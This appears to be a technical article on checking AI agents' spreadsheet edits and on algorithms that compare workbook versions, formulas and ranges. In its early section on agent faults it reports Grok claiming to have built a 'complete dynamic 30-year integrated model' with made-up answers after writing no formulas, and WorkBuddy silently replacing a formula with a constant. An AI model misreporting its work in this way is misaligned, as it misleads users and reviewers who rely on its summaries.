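Excel can keep a formula's references pointing at the right cells, but it doesn't stop an agent from typing a constant where a formula belongs. In the same study, the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT were especially prone to this error, and their workbooks were worse overall than those from Claude's web version.

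The software that connects a model to the workbook also affects accuracy. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested one model, GLM-5, with four sets of tools on 50 tasks. The share of correct target cells varied by only about four percentage points, but the share of fully correct workbooks was 15.5% with the best tools and 8.7% with two of the others. A model's result may not apply to every product that uses it.

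### Which faults to expect, and how often

*Typed constants* appear in nearly all of these studies. When GPT-5.4 built workbooks for Yen and colleagues, 24.7% of the cells in its answer sheets held plain numbers instead of references to the calculations. In an extreme case, Claude's Excel version filled an entire financial model with typed numbers, including revenue, which should have been calculated as orders multiplied by price.

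Overwriting an existing formula, as the agent did in F4, is a different fault, and none of these studies measures how often it happens. Wu and Wu describe a case in which WorkBuddy's workbook showed the right values, but one of them no longer changed when the source data did. The person who ran the test said WorkBuddy had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant.

*Wrong ranges* have no measured frequency either, but *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested how well agents repair them. It planted averages that covered the wrong cells, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 27% of the affected target cells. GPT-5.2 did best, with 38%. The agents knew that the workbook contained errors but not where or of what kind, so asking an agent to look for mistakes in a finished workbook is a weak safeguard against wrong ranges.

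An agent can choose the right calculation but refer to the wrong cells. In one banking model, Claude Opus 4.6 filled the gaps with textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but the references did not match the workbook's rows. Only 4.1% of the target cells were right. An automated analysis of Claude's failures found that the two leading causes were inspecting too little of the workbook and choosing the wrong cells to change. A reviewer should check what each reference points to, even if the formula looks sensible.

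*Changes outside the request* are easy to miss because, as *SheetAlign* (2026) points out, an agent's program can run successfully and still modify unintended cells. The best available figures are the 10% and 18% from the medium tasks, but they also include presentations and documents, and they don't separate changed formulas from changed styles. These studies give no rate for damage to formulas alone.

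*Unfinished work* becomes more common as tasks get harder. In tests by Yen and colleagues, Grok 4.20 wrote no formulas in 12 of 206 tasks, and Kimi K2.5 wrote none in 39. ChatGPT's Excel version once built a working model but left the answer sheet empty.

An agent's false report can hide an empty sheet that would otherwise be easy to notice. On one hard task, Grok stopped after eight commands without adding any formulas. It then reported that it had built a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model" and gave made-up answers. The researchers saw this only with Grok, and they give no rate for less obvious errors in agents' reports. A reviewer still needs a list of changes taken from the two files, because an agent's summary may be wrong.

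## Matching the sheets, rows and columns of two versions

To list the changes between two files, a program must first determine which cells to compare. The simplest method is to compare cells with the same address, such as A1 in one file with A1 in the other. If two sheets have the same structure, a person can do this without special software. *Information and Data Quality in Spreadsheets* (2008) suggests copying one sheet and using Excel's Paste Special command to subtract its numbers from the other's. Any nonzero result marks a difference.

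One inserted row is enough to make this method unreliable. If someone inserts a row at the top of a table with 1,000 rows and 6 columns, they add only 6 cells, but all the old cells move down, so up to 6,000 of the old addresses now hold something different. In the forecast, the effect is smaller because the agent put West near the bottom. Comparing by address gives nine differences: F4, all six cells of row 7, and two cells in row 8. The differences in row 7 are misleading because they make it look as if the agent changed the label from Total to West and rewrote the total from `=SUM(F2:F6)` to `=SUM(B7:E7)`.

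Programs that compare text files have long been able to match two versions, but they don't work directly on workbooks. Meerkerk explains that an Excel file is a compressed package of smaller files, and that saving it again can change the package in ways unrelated to the user's edits. For example, if a word appears in several cells, Excel may store it once in a shared list and put references to the list in the cells. A program therefore has to extract the cells from the package before matching them.

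### The longest common subsequence

Most text comparison programs look for the longest common subsequence of two files, which is the longest list of items that appear in both files in the same order, possibly with other items between them. The program treats these items as unchanged, the other items in the old file as deleted, and the other items in the new file as inserted.

When comparing spreadsheets, a program can treat each row as one item. To avoid comparing whole rows repeatedly, it can turn each row's contents into a single number, called a hash. Equal rows always have the same hash, and different rows almost never do.

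The standard method fills in a table in which each entry *L*(*i*, *j*) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* old rows and the first *j* new rows. If old row *i* equals new row *j*, then *L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1. Otherwise, *L*(*i*, *j*) is the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1). The next table applies this method to the forecast, leaving out the headings and comparing formulas in A1 notation. The old rows are down the side and the new rows are across the top.

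| | North | South | East | Centre | Coast | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| East | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coast | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The 5 in the bottom right corner means that five of the six old rows have a match. The program finds them by working back from that corner. The two totals match. West has no match, so it is an insertion. Next, Coast and Centre each match, East does not, and South and North each match.

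The East row fails to match because the agent overwrote F4, which changed the row's hash. The program therefore reports the old East row as deleted and the new one as inserted, even though five of the six cells are the same. It can avoid this by adding to the score the share of cells that agree in each pair of rows, rather than 1 for an identical pair and 0 for any other. Pairing the two East rows then adds 5/6, which is better than leaving both unmatched, and the program can report a single changed cell.

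The number of matching rows also depends on the notation. In R1C1 notation, the rows for East and the total have both changed, so only four of the six old rows match exactly. But if the agent had inserted West above North, Excel would have adjusted the references in every row below. No old row would then match in A1 notation, while every row except East would match in R1C1 notation.

The table has one entry for every pair of old and new rows, so two sheets with 10,000 rows each need 100 million entries. Removing the matching rows at the start and end first makes the table smaller. In the forecast, removing North, South and the total leaves three old rows and four new ones, which reduces the table from 42 entries to 12. Meerkerk reports that with this shortcut and a fast algorithm, comparing sheets of more than 10,000 rows takes only a few milliseconds.

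### Matching rows and columns together

Now suppose someone inserts a column for each region's manager between the names and the first quarter. Every row has a new cell, so no row hash matches. The program has to ignore the new column to match the rows, but it can't identify that column until it has matched them.

*GriTS* (Smock, Pesala and Abraham, 2022) defines the problem formally. The task is to select rows and columns from the old sheet *A* and the new sheet *B*, keeping their order, to form two smaller grids *A*′ and *B*′ of the same size. The selection should maximise the sum of *f*(*A*′ᵢⱼ, *B*′ᵢⱼ) over all positions, where *f* is 1 if the two cells are equal and 0 otherwise. This problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case exactly without its running time growing extremely fast as the sheets get larger, so practical programs use approximations.

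Chambers, Erwig and Luckey (2010) designed SheetDiff, an early matching algorithm, to help people choose which of several accumulated versions of a budget or grading spreadsheet to reuse. According to Meerkerk, SheetDiff finds the row and the column with the most differing cells. It then tries four edits to the old sheet: deleting that row, deleting that column, inserting the new version's row, or inserting the new version's column. It keeps the edit that leaves the fewest differences and repeats the process until the sheets are similar enough. Any cells that still differ become individual changes.

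This works well on the forecast. Row 7 and column F have the most differences when cells are compared by address. Inserting the new row 7 leaves only F4 different, while each of the other three edits leaves at least nine differences. But SheetDiff is a greedy algorithm: it takes the best immediate step and never goes back to try a different one. On harder sheets, it can insert a row and later delete it, and sometimes it never finishes.

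In 2012 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed RowColAlign, which matches rows using two nested longest common subsequence calculations. The inner one counts how many cells each pair of old and new rows shares in the same order. The outer one uses these counts to choose the best matching of rows. The algorithm matches columns the same way, removes unmatched rows and columns, and compares the remaining cells one by one.

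In the managers example, the inner calculation can skip the new cell in each row, so the old and new North rows still share six cells in R1C1 notation. The old North row and the new South row share only the yearly sum. The outer calculation therefore pairs the two North rows, even though no row is identical in both versions.

These inner calculations make the running time grow as *n*⁴ for two sheets with *n* rows and *n* columns, because there are *n*² pairs of rows and each pair takes about *n*² steps. Sheets with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would need about a trillion steps. Narrow tables need far fewer. With 1,000 rows and 6 columns, matching the rows takes about 36 million steps.

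Harutyunyan and colleagues tested two algorithms, SheetDiff and RowColAlign, on randomly generated sheets. They deleted rows and columns and changed cells at random, then checked whether each algorithm recovered the edits. Meerkerk reports that on the hardest sheets SheetDiff had error rates of 52%, 60% and 96%, depending on how many different values a cell could have, while RowColAlign made no errors.

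That is strong evidence that RowColAlign is better than SheetDiff, but weaker evidence that it will work on real workbooks, because the test included no formulas and its edits were exactly the kinds that RowColAlign looks for. People also sort tables and move blocks of cells, which the test did not cover.

Some evidence from real tables suggests that matching rows and columns separately loses little accuracy. Smock and colleagues used a similar method to compare tables from documents with software's attempts to read them. Their method calculates an upper and a lower limit for the best possible match, and the two limits were almost equal on a large collection of tables. However, two versions of a workbook can differ in other ways.

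### CompareXL

Meerkerk built CompareXL, a tool that uses RowColAlign only where methods that need less computation fail. It first analyses the structure of both workbooks, then detects changes in the matched parts, and finally groups the changes into a shorter list.

The structure analysis starts by hashing every filled cell, using the formula if there is one and the value if not. To get the hash of a row, CompareXL multiplies each cell's hash by its column number and adds the results, so the same value in a different column gives a different sum. It hashes columns in the same way, using row numbers. The tool might miss a change if a cell's new hash happens to match its old one, but this is very unlikely because there are over four billion possible hashes.

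CompareXL normally converts formulas to R1C1 notation before hashing them. Meerkerk found that keeping A1 notation was faster on sheets of more than 10,000 rows, but that it matched fewer rows after an insertion.

The tool then finds the longest common subsequence of the row hashes and of the column hashes, and continues with whichever direction has more matches. In the forecast, West's row adds a cell to every column, so every column has changed and CompareXL works by rows. It skips the four rows that match exactly and passes the rest to RowColAlign in two groups. The first group contains the old and new East rows, and the second contains the old total row, the West row and the new total row. RowColAlign should pair the two Easts and the two totals and leave West as an insertion.

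Meerkerk made two changes to RowColAlign to prevent bad matches. Empty cells count half as much as filled ones, because mostly empty rows were often matched with the wrong row. Two rows must also agree in at least 5% of their cells. This rules out chance matches in a wide sheet, but in a six-column table one agreeing cell is enough to meet the threshold.

After matching the rows and columns, CompareXL compares the cells in each pair and groups the changes. Neighbouring changed cells become one entry, and so does an inserted row with its contents. In one of Meerkerk's examples, a user creates a sheet and imports 100,000 rows with 10 columns, and the million inserted values appear as one inserted sheet. The agent's edits to the forecast would appear as three entries: the inserted row, the overwritten formula in F4, and the new costs.

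Meerkerk tested whether CompareXL could find known changes between faulty workbooks from the energy company Enron and their corrected versions. The workbook pairs came from *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus* (Schmitz and Jannach, 2016). CompareXL found 29 of the 31 changes, but the test didn't count false reports. The result is also weak evidence about alignment, because the listed changes were corrections to formulas, values and labels, not inserted or moved rows.

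In a larger test on 1,973 pairs of workbook versions, CompareXL produced a result for 1,868 (95%), taking no more than a tenth of a second for 69% of those. Meerkerk did not check whether the results in this test were correct.

CompareXL finished comparing 13 of 16 pairs of large workbooks within an hour. The largest of these, at 35 megabytes, took under three minutes. The other three failed because of the number of differences rather than size alone, since CompareXL could compare each workbook with an identical copy in under a minute. This could matter for agents that rebuild a workbook instead of editing it, because almost every row may then need the slow algorithm.

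Six users made their own edits and judged the output. Five rated the detection of row and column changes as only "sometimes correct", and all the mistakes came from combinations of row and column edits. Inserting one row and one column changes every row and column hash, so CompareXL can't skip anything and has to run RowColAlign on the whole sheet.

### Sorted rows and moved blocks

All these methods assume that matching rows stay in the same order. Sorting breaks this assumption. In the original forecast, the regions run from the largest yearly sum to the smallest. If a user sorts them from smallest to largest, a common subsequence can keep only one region and the total. A comparison would then show the other four regions as both deleted and inserted, though no figure has changed.

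Matching by similarity can make this worse. Row 2 held North before the sort and holds Coast after it. Their yearly sums have the same R1C1 formula, so the two rows match in one cell out of six, which is enough to meet CompareXL's 5% rule. The tool could then pair them and report that North had become Coast and that its first-quarter sales had fallen from 100 to 40.

A key column avoids this. Its values, such as customer numbers or the region names in the forecast, identify the rows. The program pairs rows with the same key wherever they are, then compares their contents. It can still use the longest common subsequence to find which rows moved. If someone moves Coast to the top, for example, the other regions keep their order and only Coast counts as moved.

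Keys work best for lists of records, such as customers, invoices or staff, where the order has no meaning. They also help detect a faulty sort that moved the names but not the numbers beside them, because the comparison will show changed numbers for most names.

A key has to be unique and stable. If region names are the key and someone renames Centre to Central, the program will report one deleted region and one inserted region. Financial models often repeat labels such as "Total" or "Growth" in every block, and their formulas may depend on the row above, so matching their rows by order usually works better. A program can also match rows by key where possible and by order for the rest.

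Moved blocks cause similar trouble. None of the ten comparison tools Meerkerk tested recognised a moved block. When Meerkerk moved ten cells, the tools that correctly compared cells reported ten deletions and ten insertions. CompareXL doesn't detect moves either, though Meerkerk suggests looking for deleted cells whose contents reappear among the inserted ones.

When a formula appears hundreds of times, identical contents are weak evidence that two cells match. Schmitz and Jannach therefore also looked at the neighbouring cells. If a formula reappeared elsewhere with identical surroundings, they assumed that the whole area had moved. This fails if the user edited the area after moving it. Har-Tal and Spiro (2021) patented another approach, *System and method for cell comparison between spreadsheets*, which gives each filled cell an identifier and tracks the cell by its characteristics.

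A program can also match formula blocks instead of rows. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (2009) describes a sheet as a list of rectangles, each with a position, size and R1C1 formula. In the forecast, the yearly sums would split into two rectangles, showing where the agent broke the block. But an insertion still moves every rectangle below it, so the program has to allow for that when it compares positions.

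### Side-by-side tables

Excel can insert cells in part of a row and push down only the cells below them. If a sheet has two tables side by side, this moves one and leaves the other in place. Suppose both tables have 1,000 rows, the left has 6 columns and the right has 3, and a user inserts a row of six cells at the top of the left table. If a comparison program matches each old row with the new row one position lower, the left table lines up, but up to 3,000 cells on the right appear to have changed. Matching rows by number lines up the right table instead, but makes up to 6,000 cells on the left appear to have changed.

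No way of matching whole rows is right for both tables. Two of Meerkerk's six users had this problem with CompareXL. The solution is to find the separate tables first, perhaps from the empty columns between them, and align each one on its own. The tables are easy to find when there is a clear gap between them, but many sheets have notes or stray totals there.

### Renamed sheets

A program has to match sheets before it can match rows. CompareXL first pairs sheets with the same name. For the rest, it uses an internal identifier that Excel gives each new sheet and keeps when the user renames the sheet. It treats any sheets that are still unmatched as deleted or inserted.

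Matching sheets by name can pair the wrong ones. For example, at the end of the month a user might rename the sheet Current month to Previous month and add a new Current month. Matching by name would then pair the old month's figures with the new month's, so almost everything would seem to have changed. Matching by identifier first would pair the old figures with themselves.

If an agent builds a new workbook, identifiers can't link its sheets to the old ones, so a program has to compare their contents. *SpreadCluster* (2017), a method for finding versions of the same workbook, counts the words in each sheet's headings and measures how similar the counts are. Two sheets match if this similarity is high enough and their names are also similar. To match a renamed sheet, a program would have to ignore names and compare only the headings.

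### Duplicate rows

If a table contains identical rows, there may be several longest common subsequences. Suppose rows 5 and 6 are the same and a user inserts another copy above them. The new sheet has three identical rows, and the program can't determine which is new.

This affects formulas elsewhere, even though the rows are the same. When the user inserted the row, Excel changed a reference to F5 into F6. If the program places the insertion below the two old rows, it calculates that the reference should still be F5 and reports a formula change that the user never made. Blank rows can cause the same problem.

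### How to recognise a wrong match

A reviewer can often spot a wrong match from the pattern of changes. If a row's label and nearly all its numbers have changed, the program has probably paired two different rows. If the same label appears in both a deleted row and an inserted row, the row has probably moved or changed slightly. If nearly every cell below a certain row has changed, the program has probably missed an insertion or deletion there. The reviewer can then check the labels of the paired rows, or rerun the comparison with a key column if the program allows it.

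Comparing two versions of a file can't always show how it was edited. Meerkerk points out that deleting a row and inserting a different one in its place gives the same result as retyping every cell in it. CompareXL reports this as changed cells, because showing a deletion and an insertion at the same position would be confusing. To find out which edits the agent made, a reviewer would need a record of its commands.

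A wrong match usually makes a comparison longer and harder to read but does not hide changes, because a program that reports every difference still gives correct instructions for turning the old sheet into the new one. A wrong match can hide a change if the program leaves out references that Excel adjusted automatically. Suppose an agent edits a reference from F5 to F6, and the program wrongly places an inserted row above row 5. The program will mistake the agent's edit for Excel's automatic adjustment and leave it out of the comparison.

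## Comparing formulas and ranges

Once a program has matched the rows of two versions, it can compare the formulas in each pair of cells. Checking only for identical text can mislead, because inserting a row can change the text of a formula nobody edited and leave the text of a faulty one unchanged. A program can compare the formulas in A1 notation, compare them in R1C1 notation, or work out how each old formula should read after the insertion and compare that with the new one. These three tests give different results for the forecast.

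### Three tests on the forecast

In A1 notation, the total is `=SUM(F2:F6)` in both versions, so the first test misses the error in that formula. The test does report a change to Revenue on the Summary sheet, which went from `=Forecast!F7` to `=Forecast!F8`, but the new formula is correct.

In R1C1 notation, both formulas changed. The total changed from `=SUM(R[-5]C:R[-1]C)` to `=SUM(R[-6]C:R[-2]C)`, and revenue changed from `=Forecast!R[6]C[4]` to `=Forecast!R[7]C[4]` because the total is now one row further down. R1C1 notation prevents false alarms only when a formula moves together with the cells it refers to. A relative reference that crosses the inserted row changes, and so does an absolute reference to any cell below that row. If column G held each region's share of the total, every formula there would change from `=RC[-1]/R7C6` to `=RC[-1]/R8C6`.

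The third test adjusts each old reference for the inserted row, as Excel would, and compares the result with the new formula. The range `F2:F6` lies above the inserted row and stays the same, while `Forecast!F7` becomes `Forecast!F8`. Both match the new formulas, so the test shows no change in either.

The table adds two cases in which the total would be correct. In one, the agent extends the range itself. In the other, it inserts West above Coast, and Excel extends the range.

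| Formula | A1 text | R1C1 text | Translated references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total as the agent left it | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged |
| Revenue, which Excel adjusted | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Total if the agent had extended it to `=SUM(F2:F7)` | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Total if the agent had inserted West above Coast | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |

Translation gives the shortest list because it removes the false alarms from references that Excel adjusted. But it doesn't report the faulty total, and it would report a change if the agent had corrected the total, so a correct edit would give the reviewer more to check. The R1C1 test reports the faulty total, but it also reports a change when Excel extends the range correctly. A reviewer who relied on it would have to examine every formula whose references cross the inserted row.

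### How a program translates a reference

Meerkerk's CompareXL translates the old formula's references to match the new workbook. It first splits the formula into pieces, so `=SUM(F2:F6)` becomes `=`, `SUM`, `(`, `F2:F6` and `)`. It copies every piece that isn't a reference. In each reference, it updates the sheet name if the user renamed the sheet, then adjusts for deleted and inserted rows and columns. It handles deleted rows from the bottom up, so that removing one doesn't change the numbers of those still to be handled. Finally, it rejoins the pieces and compares the result with the new formula.

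If a user deletes Coast's row from the original forecast, Excel shortens the total to `=SUM(F2:F5)`. A program that translated the two ends of the range separately would wrongly report the formula as broken, because F6 no longer exists.

Translation can also catch a reference that should have moved but didn't. If the agent had inserted the row with openpyxl, the revenue formula would still be `=Forecast!F7`, which would now point to West's yearly sum. The first two tests would miss this error because the formula's text would be unchanged in both A1 and R1C1 notation. Translating the old formula gives `=Forecast!F8`, so the program would report a difference. It should show this expected formula as well as the old one, because a report that `=Forecast!F7` had changed to `=Forecast!F7` would make no sense to a reviewer.

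When a user deletes a cell that a formula needs, Excel replaces the reference with the error `#REF!`. CompareXL makes the same replacement in its translated formula, so its formula matches Excel's and it reports only the deletion. A manager at an insurance company told Meerkerk that such errors often appear after complicated edits, and that he often can't find the edit that caused them. A comparison for this manager would have to list new `#REF!` errors separately, even though Excel creates them automatically.

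Meerkerk says that if CompareXL reports no changes to the model, the user is guaranteed that nobody changed a formula. That is useful if the user wanted only new data, but the formulas may still be wrong. In the test on corrected Enron workbooks, CompareXL found all 12 corrections to faulty ranges. Translation detects these corrections because somebody edited the range, but it doesn't detect the error in the forecast's total, which is wrong because nobody edited its range.

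### Ranges that border on an inserted row

To catch the total, a program needs another rule. For each range in the new version, it checks whether an inserted row directly above or below the range has content in the same columns. If so, it shows a warning. In the forecast, the inserted row 7 is directly below F2:F6, and F7 holds 120, so the program would warn that the total may be missing West. The same rule works for inserted columns.

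Excel's check for omitted cells examines only one version of a spreadsheet, and Hurst found that it does not work when the omitted cell holds a formula. A comparison program can identify which row is new, so it can apply the check to both numbers and formulas.

Knowing which row is new also avoids some of Excel's false alarms. In the forum thread *Excel "formula omits adjacent cells"*, a user asks why Excel marks a correct sum that leaves out neighbouring cells on purpose. The border rule ignores those cells if they were already in the old version. In another thread, Phil T describes getting the same warning for a column of numbers with a date as its heading, and a reply explains that Excel stores dates as numbers. The border rule would ignore the date too, unless somebody had just inserted it.

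Other false alarms remain. If a user inserts a row below Coast to show the largest region's sales, the total should not include it. Inserting a column for last year's sales between the fourth quarter and the yearly sum would produce a warning for every region. Some ranges cover only part of a column by design, such as an average of the first four quarters in a growing list. In *How do I suppress error flags for "Inconsistent Formula" and "Formula omits adjacent cells"*, a user complains that Excel flags a MAX formula of this kind again every time the formula moves, even after the user has set Excel to ignore the error.

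A program could rank the warnings by how closely the omitted cell resembles the cells in the range. West's yearly sum has the same R1C1 formula as Centre's and Coast's, so it very likely belongs in the total. A cell with `=MAX(F2:F6)` doesn't resemble them and should get a weaker warning, or none. This doesn't work for typed numbers, which have no formula to compare, so the program might have to show the warning and let the reviewer decide.

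The rule can also miss faults. It would miss this one if the agent had left a blank row between Coast and West, because West would not border the range, or if the agent had typed West's figures into an existing empty row, because no row would have been inserted. A program can cover these cases by looking past blank rows and treating newly filled rows as inserted. The rule should also apply to ranges in formulas other than sums. If a lookup formula's range leaves out a new product in a price list, the formula may return an error or, in an approximate search, the price of a different product.

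### Grouping changes by formula block

Suppose a sheet has 500 orders, with prices in column D, quantities in column E and amounts in column F. The user asks an agent to apply the discount in H1, and the agent changes `=D2*E2` to `=D2*E2*(1-$H$1)`, with the matching change in every other row. A cell-by-cell comparison lists 500 changes, each with different text. In R1C1 notation, every formula changes from `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]` to `=RC[-2]*RC[-1]*(1-R1C8)`, so a comparison program can report one change to F2:F501.

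*On the Refinement of Spreadsheet Smells by means of Structure Information* (2018) calls cells with identical R1C1 formulas copy-equivalent. A program should group changed cells only if their old formulas are copy-equivalent and their new formulas are too. It should translate references first, so that it doesn't count formulas that Excel adjusted as changes.

If the agent missed row 312, an ordinary list of changes would not mention F312, because its formula did not change. A comparison by block could show that the formula changed in 499 of the 500 cells and that F312 is the exception. The reviewer could then check the new formula once and ask why F312 was different.

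*SpreadCluster* describes a real error in a gas storage workbook. Someone made the July version from the June one and changed the constant 30 to 31 in the formulas, but missed E15. The error would change the result only if someone entered a nonzero number in D15, so comparing results might not reveal it.

How a program groups changes determines whether exceptions are visible. CompareXL groups changed cells that are next to each other, even if their formulas differ. If the agent had used the wrong discount cell in row 312, CompareXL would put that change in the same entry as the other 499. The user would have to expand the entry and read the list to find the error.

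O'Beirne (2014), in *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire*, shows how much grouping can shorten a list of formulas. Microsoft's Inquire add-in lists every formula on its own line in A1 notation, which makes it hard to notice that one formula in a column of sums subtracts 80 at the end. XLTest, another tool, groups formulas by their R1C1 form, with one line for the 23 ordinary sums and another for the one with `-80`. O'Beirne sells XLTest, so he is not a neutral judge, but the difference between the two lists is easy to see.

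Grouping matters more in larger workbooks. Meerkerk describes FormulaMatch, an algorithm by Jansen and colleagues that compares only the unique R1C1 formulas of two versions. One model they studied had about 100,000 formulas, and moving a single cell could change thousands of them. FormulaMatch pairs each old formula with the most similar new one, which worked well when both versions had the same number of unique formulas. When somebody had added or deleted formulas, the researchers needed a more sophisticated matching method.

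Comparing a formula with its neighbours can also reveal a fault that both translation and the border rule miss. Suppose column G of the original forecast holds a running total, and Coast's formula in G6 is `=G5+F6`. The agent inserts West above Coast and fills in West's running total. Coast moves to row 7, and Excel changes its formula to `=G5+F7`. The formula still adds to Centre's running total in G5 and skips West, so it shows 1,480 instead of 1,600. Translation shows no change because Excel made the adjustment, and the border rule doesn't apply because the formula has no range. But in R1C1 notation, Coast's formula now begins with `R[-2]C`, while its neighbours' formulas begin with `R[-1]C`.

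A comparison program therefore needs both methods, because translation is better for comparing a formula with its older version and R1C1 notation is better for comparing it with its neighbours in the same version. Excel has its own check for formulas that differ from those nearby, but Microsoft's *Fix an inconsistent formula* explains that users can ignore the warnings or turn the check off.

### DiffXL and levels of risk

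John Hunt's *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* proposes DiffXL, a method that compares sheets as lists of rectangles. Each rectangle holds either copies of one formula or only constants. In Hunt's example, a sheet of six rows and five columns becomes eight rectangles. It would become five if one number had not been typed in among the formulas.

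For a rectangle of constants, DiffXL joins the contents of all the cells into one text, with a separator between them, and calculates a checksum from it. This checksum serves the same purpose as CompareXL's hashes. It can't show which cell changed, so the user has to open both files to find out.

A company can keep or share the list without the workbook. An outside auditor could use it to check whether the constants have changed since last year without seeing their values, although the list does show the formulas.

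DiffXL then assigns a risk level to each kind of change. By default, sorting a range is low risk, changing a heading or splitting a range is medium, and adding or deleting a sheet is high. Hunt also warns that replacing a formula with a number creates a high risk that future values will be wrong. Users can change the risk levels, since a bank and a sales department may worry about different things.

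The paper doesn't test whether these levels match the harm that changes cause. Hunt calls them subjective and doesn't settle how to combine them, such as whether three low-risk changes together make a low, medium or high risk. The default for sorting, at least, looks doubtful. Sorting is harmless if whole rows move together, but a faulty sort mixed up the police candidates' test results.

The list of risks also has no entry for a range that failed to grow. DiffXL would detect that the total's R1C1 formula changed, but it would also detect a change in revenue's. A user could not give the faulty range a higher risk because nothing would distinguish it from a normal adjustment. The levels may help a reviewer decide what to read first, but a low level is not a good reason to skip a change.

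### Comparing the parts of a formula

CompareXL shows how a formula has changed by marking deleted text in red and inserted text in green, and users liked this. A program that parses both formulas, breaking them down into functions, operators, constants and references and working out how they fit together, can also name the part that changed.

| Part that changed | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
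| Function | `=SUM(F2:F6)` | `=AVERAGE(F2:F6)` | 1,480 becomes 296 |
| Operator | `=B1-B2` | `=B1+B2` | 296 becomes 2,664 |
| Constant | `=B2*1.05` | `=B2*1.50` | 1,243.2 becomes 1,776 |
| Absolute marker | `=F2/$F$7` | `=F2/F7` | None until somebody copies the formula |
| Range end | `=SUM(F2:F6)` | `=SUM(F2:F5)` | 1,480 becomes 1,300 |

The missing dollar signs are easy to overlook because the result stays at 31.1%. But if somebody copies the formula down one row, the copy becomes `=F3/F8`, and Excel shows a division error because F8 is empty. A program that checked only which cells a formula refers to would also miss this change, because `$F$7` and `F7` refer to the same cell.

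Parsing helps most when a small change in a formula's text alters the order of calculation. For example, the margin formula `=(B1-B2)/B1` gives 20.0%, but without the brackets, Excel divides before it subtracts, and `=B1-B2/B1` gives 1,479.2. A text comparison shows two missing brackets, while a parsed comparison can show that the formula used to divide profit by revenue and now divides only costs by revenue.

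A comparison program can ignore changes that have no effect, such as extra spaces or an unnecessary pair of brackets. But formulas that refer to the same cells can give different results. If B1 contains the word "none", `=A1+B1` returns an error, while `=SUM(A1:B1)` ignores the word. *ExceLint* (2019), a tool for finding errors, compares formulas by the cells they refer to, so it treats these two as alike. That is reasonable for finding the odd formula in a block, but when comparing versions, it is safer to report the change and let the reviewer dismiss it.

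### Logic outside cell formulas

A cell's result can change even if nobody has changed its formula or the numbers it uses, because part of the calculation may be elsewhere in the workbook.

A *defined name* is a label for a range or a formula. If the name Regions refers to `Forecast!$F$2:$F$6`, the formula for the total can be `=SUM(Regions)`. If the agent changes the name to refer to `$F$2:$F$5`, the total no longer includes Coast, but its formula stays the same, so a program has to compare the names too. CompareXL matches names and translates their references in the same way as those in cells. It also checks whether a name applies to the whole workbook or to one sheet. If Regions exists as both, Excel uses the sheet's own version on that sheet, so an agent could change a formula's result just by adding a second Regions.

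*Table references* cause a similar problem. In a table called Sales, `=SUM(Sales[Year])` adds up the whole Year column. When the user adds a row to the table, the range grows but the formula stays the same. The program should compare the table's size in both versions and tell the reviewer which cells the formula now covers. If somebody renames the column, Excel rewrites every formula that uses it, and the program should treat these changes as adjusted references.

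A *spilled array* is the result of one formula that fills several cells. Entering `=F2:F6/F7` in G2 of the original forecast fills G2 to G6 with the five regions' shares. Excel's file stores a formula only in G2 and values in the other four cells, so a program that doesn't check how far the array extends could mistake those values for typed numbers. An array's size may also depend on the data. The formula `=FILTER(A2:A6,F2:F6>200)` lists the four regions with yearly sales above 200. If Coast's sales rise from 180 to 210, its name appears in a cell that used to be empty, although nobody typed anything there.

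The *LAMBDA function* lets users define their own functions, usually by storing them under a defined name. Suppose the name Margin contains `=LAMBDA(revenue,costs,(revenue-costs)/revenue)`, and the margin cell contains `=Margin(B1,B2)`. If the agent changes the definition to divide by costs instead, the original margin of 20.0% becomes 25.0%, but the formula in the cell stays the same. The program has to compare the definitions in the two versions and list every formula that uses the changed one.

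*Macros* are small programs stored in the workbook, usually written in the language VBA. A macro can overwrite cells when somebody opens the file, or define a function that cell formulas use. Excel keeps VBA code in a separate part of the file, and a program that extracts the code can compare it line by line as text. Hunt lists macros, named ranges and data connections among what DiffXL's cell comparison leaves out.

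A comparison tool can also miss changes in references to other workbooks. CompareXL missed one of the 31 known changes in the Enron test because it did not compare these references. If an agent switches a formula from this year's price file to last year's, the reviewer needs to see the file name as well as the cell.

*Number formats* control how Excel displays a value. They normally don't affect the value itself, and DiffXL ignores them. But they can mislead a reviewer who reads the grid. The format `0%` shows a margin of 15.4% as 15%, and the format `;;;` hides a cell's contents. O'Beirne criticises Inquire's workbook report for not listing cells hidden this way. A custom format can also contain fixed text, so that a cell shows "20.0%" whatever its value is.

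A number format does change the calculation when Excel's "Precision as displayed" option is on, because Excel then calculates with the rounded number on the screen instead of the full value. Hurst describes the option as potentially disastrous. In a correct version of the forecast, the margin is 21.375%, which the sheet displays as 21.4%. With the option on, any formula that used the margin would calculate with 21.4%, and changing the format to whole percentages would reduce that to 21%.

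## Tracing the effect of a change on other values

Explaining why the forecast's margin fell from 20.0% to 15.0% takes more than a list of changed formulas. A program has to follow each edit through the formulas that use the edited cell, recalculate, and find the results that changed. This won't reveal a result that should have changed but didn't, so a reviewer also needs to change some inputs and see which results change.

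### The dependency graph

A dependency graph shows a workbook's calculations as arrows from each cell or range to every formula that refers to it. In the original forecast, arrows run from each region's quarters to its yearly sum, from the yearly sums to the total, and from the total to revenue. Arrows also run from revenue to profit and margin, from costs to profit, and from profit to margin. Following the arrows from a cell leads to all its dependents.

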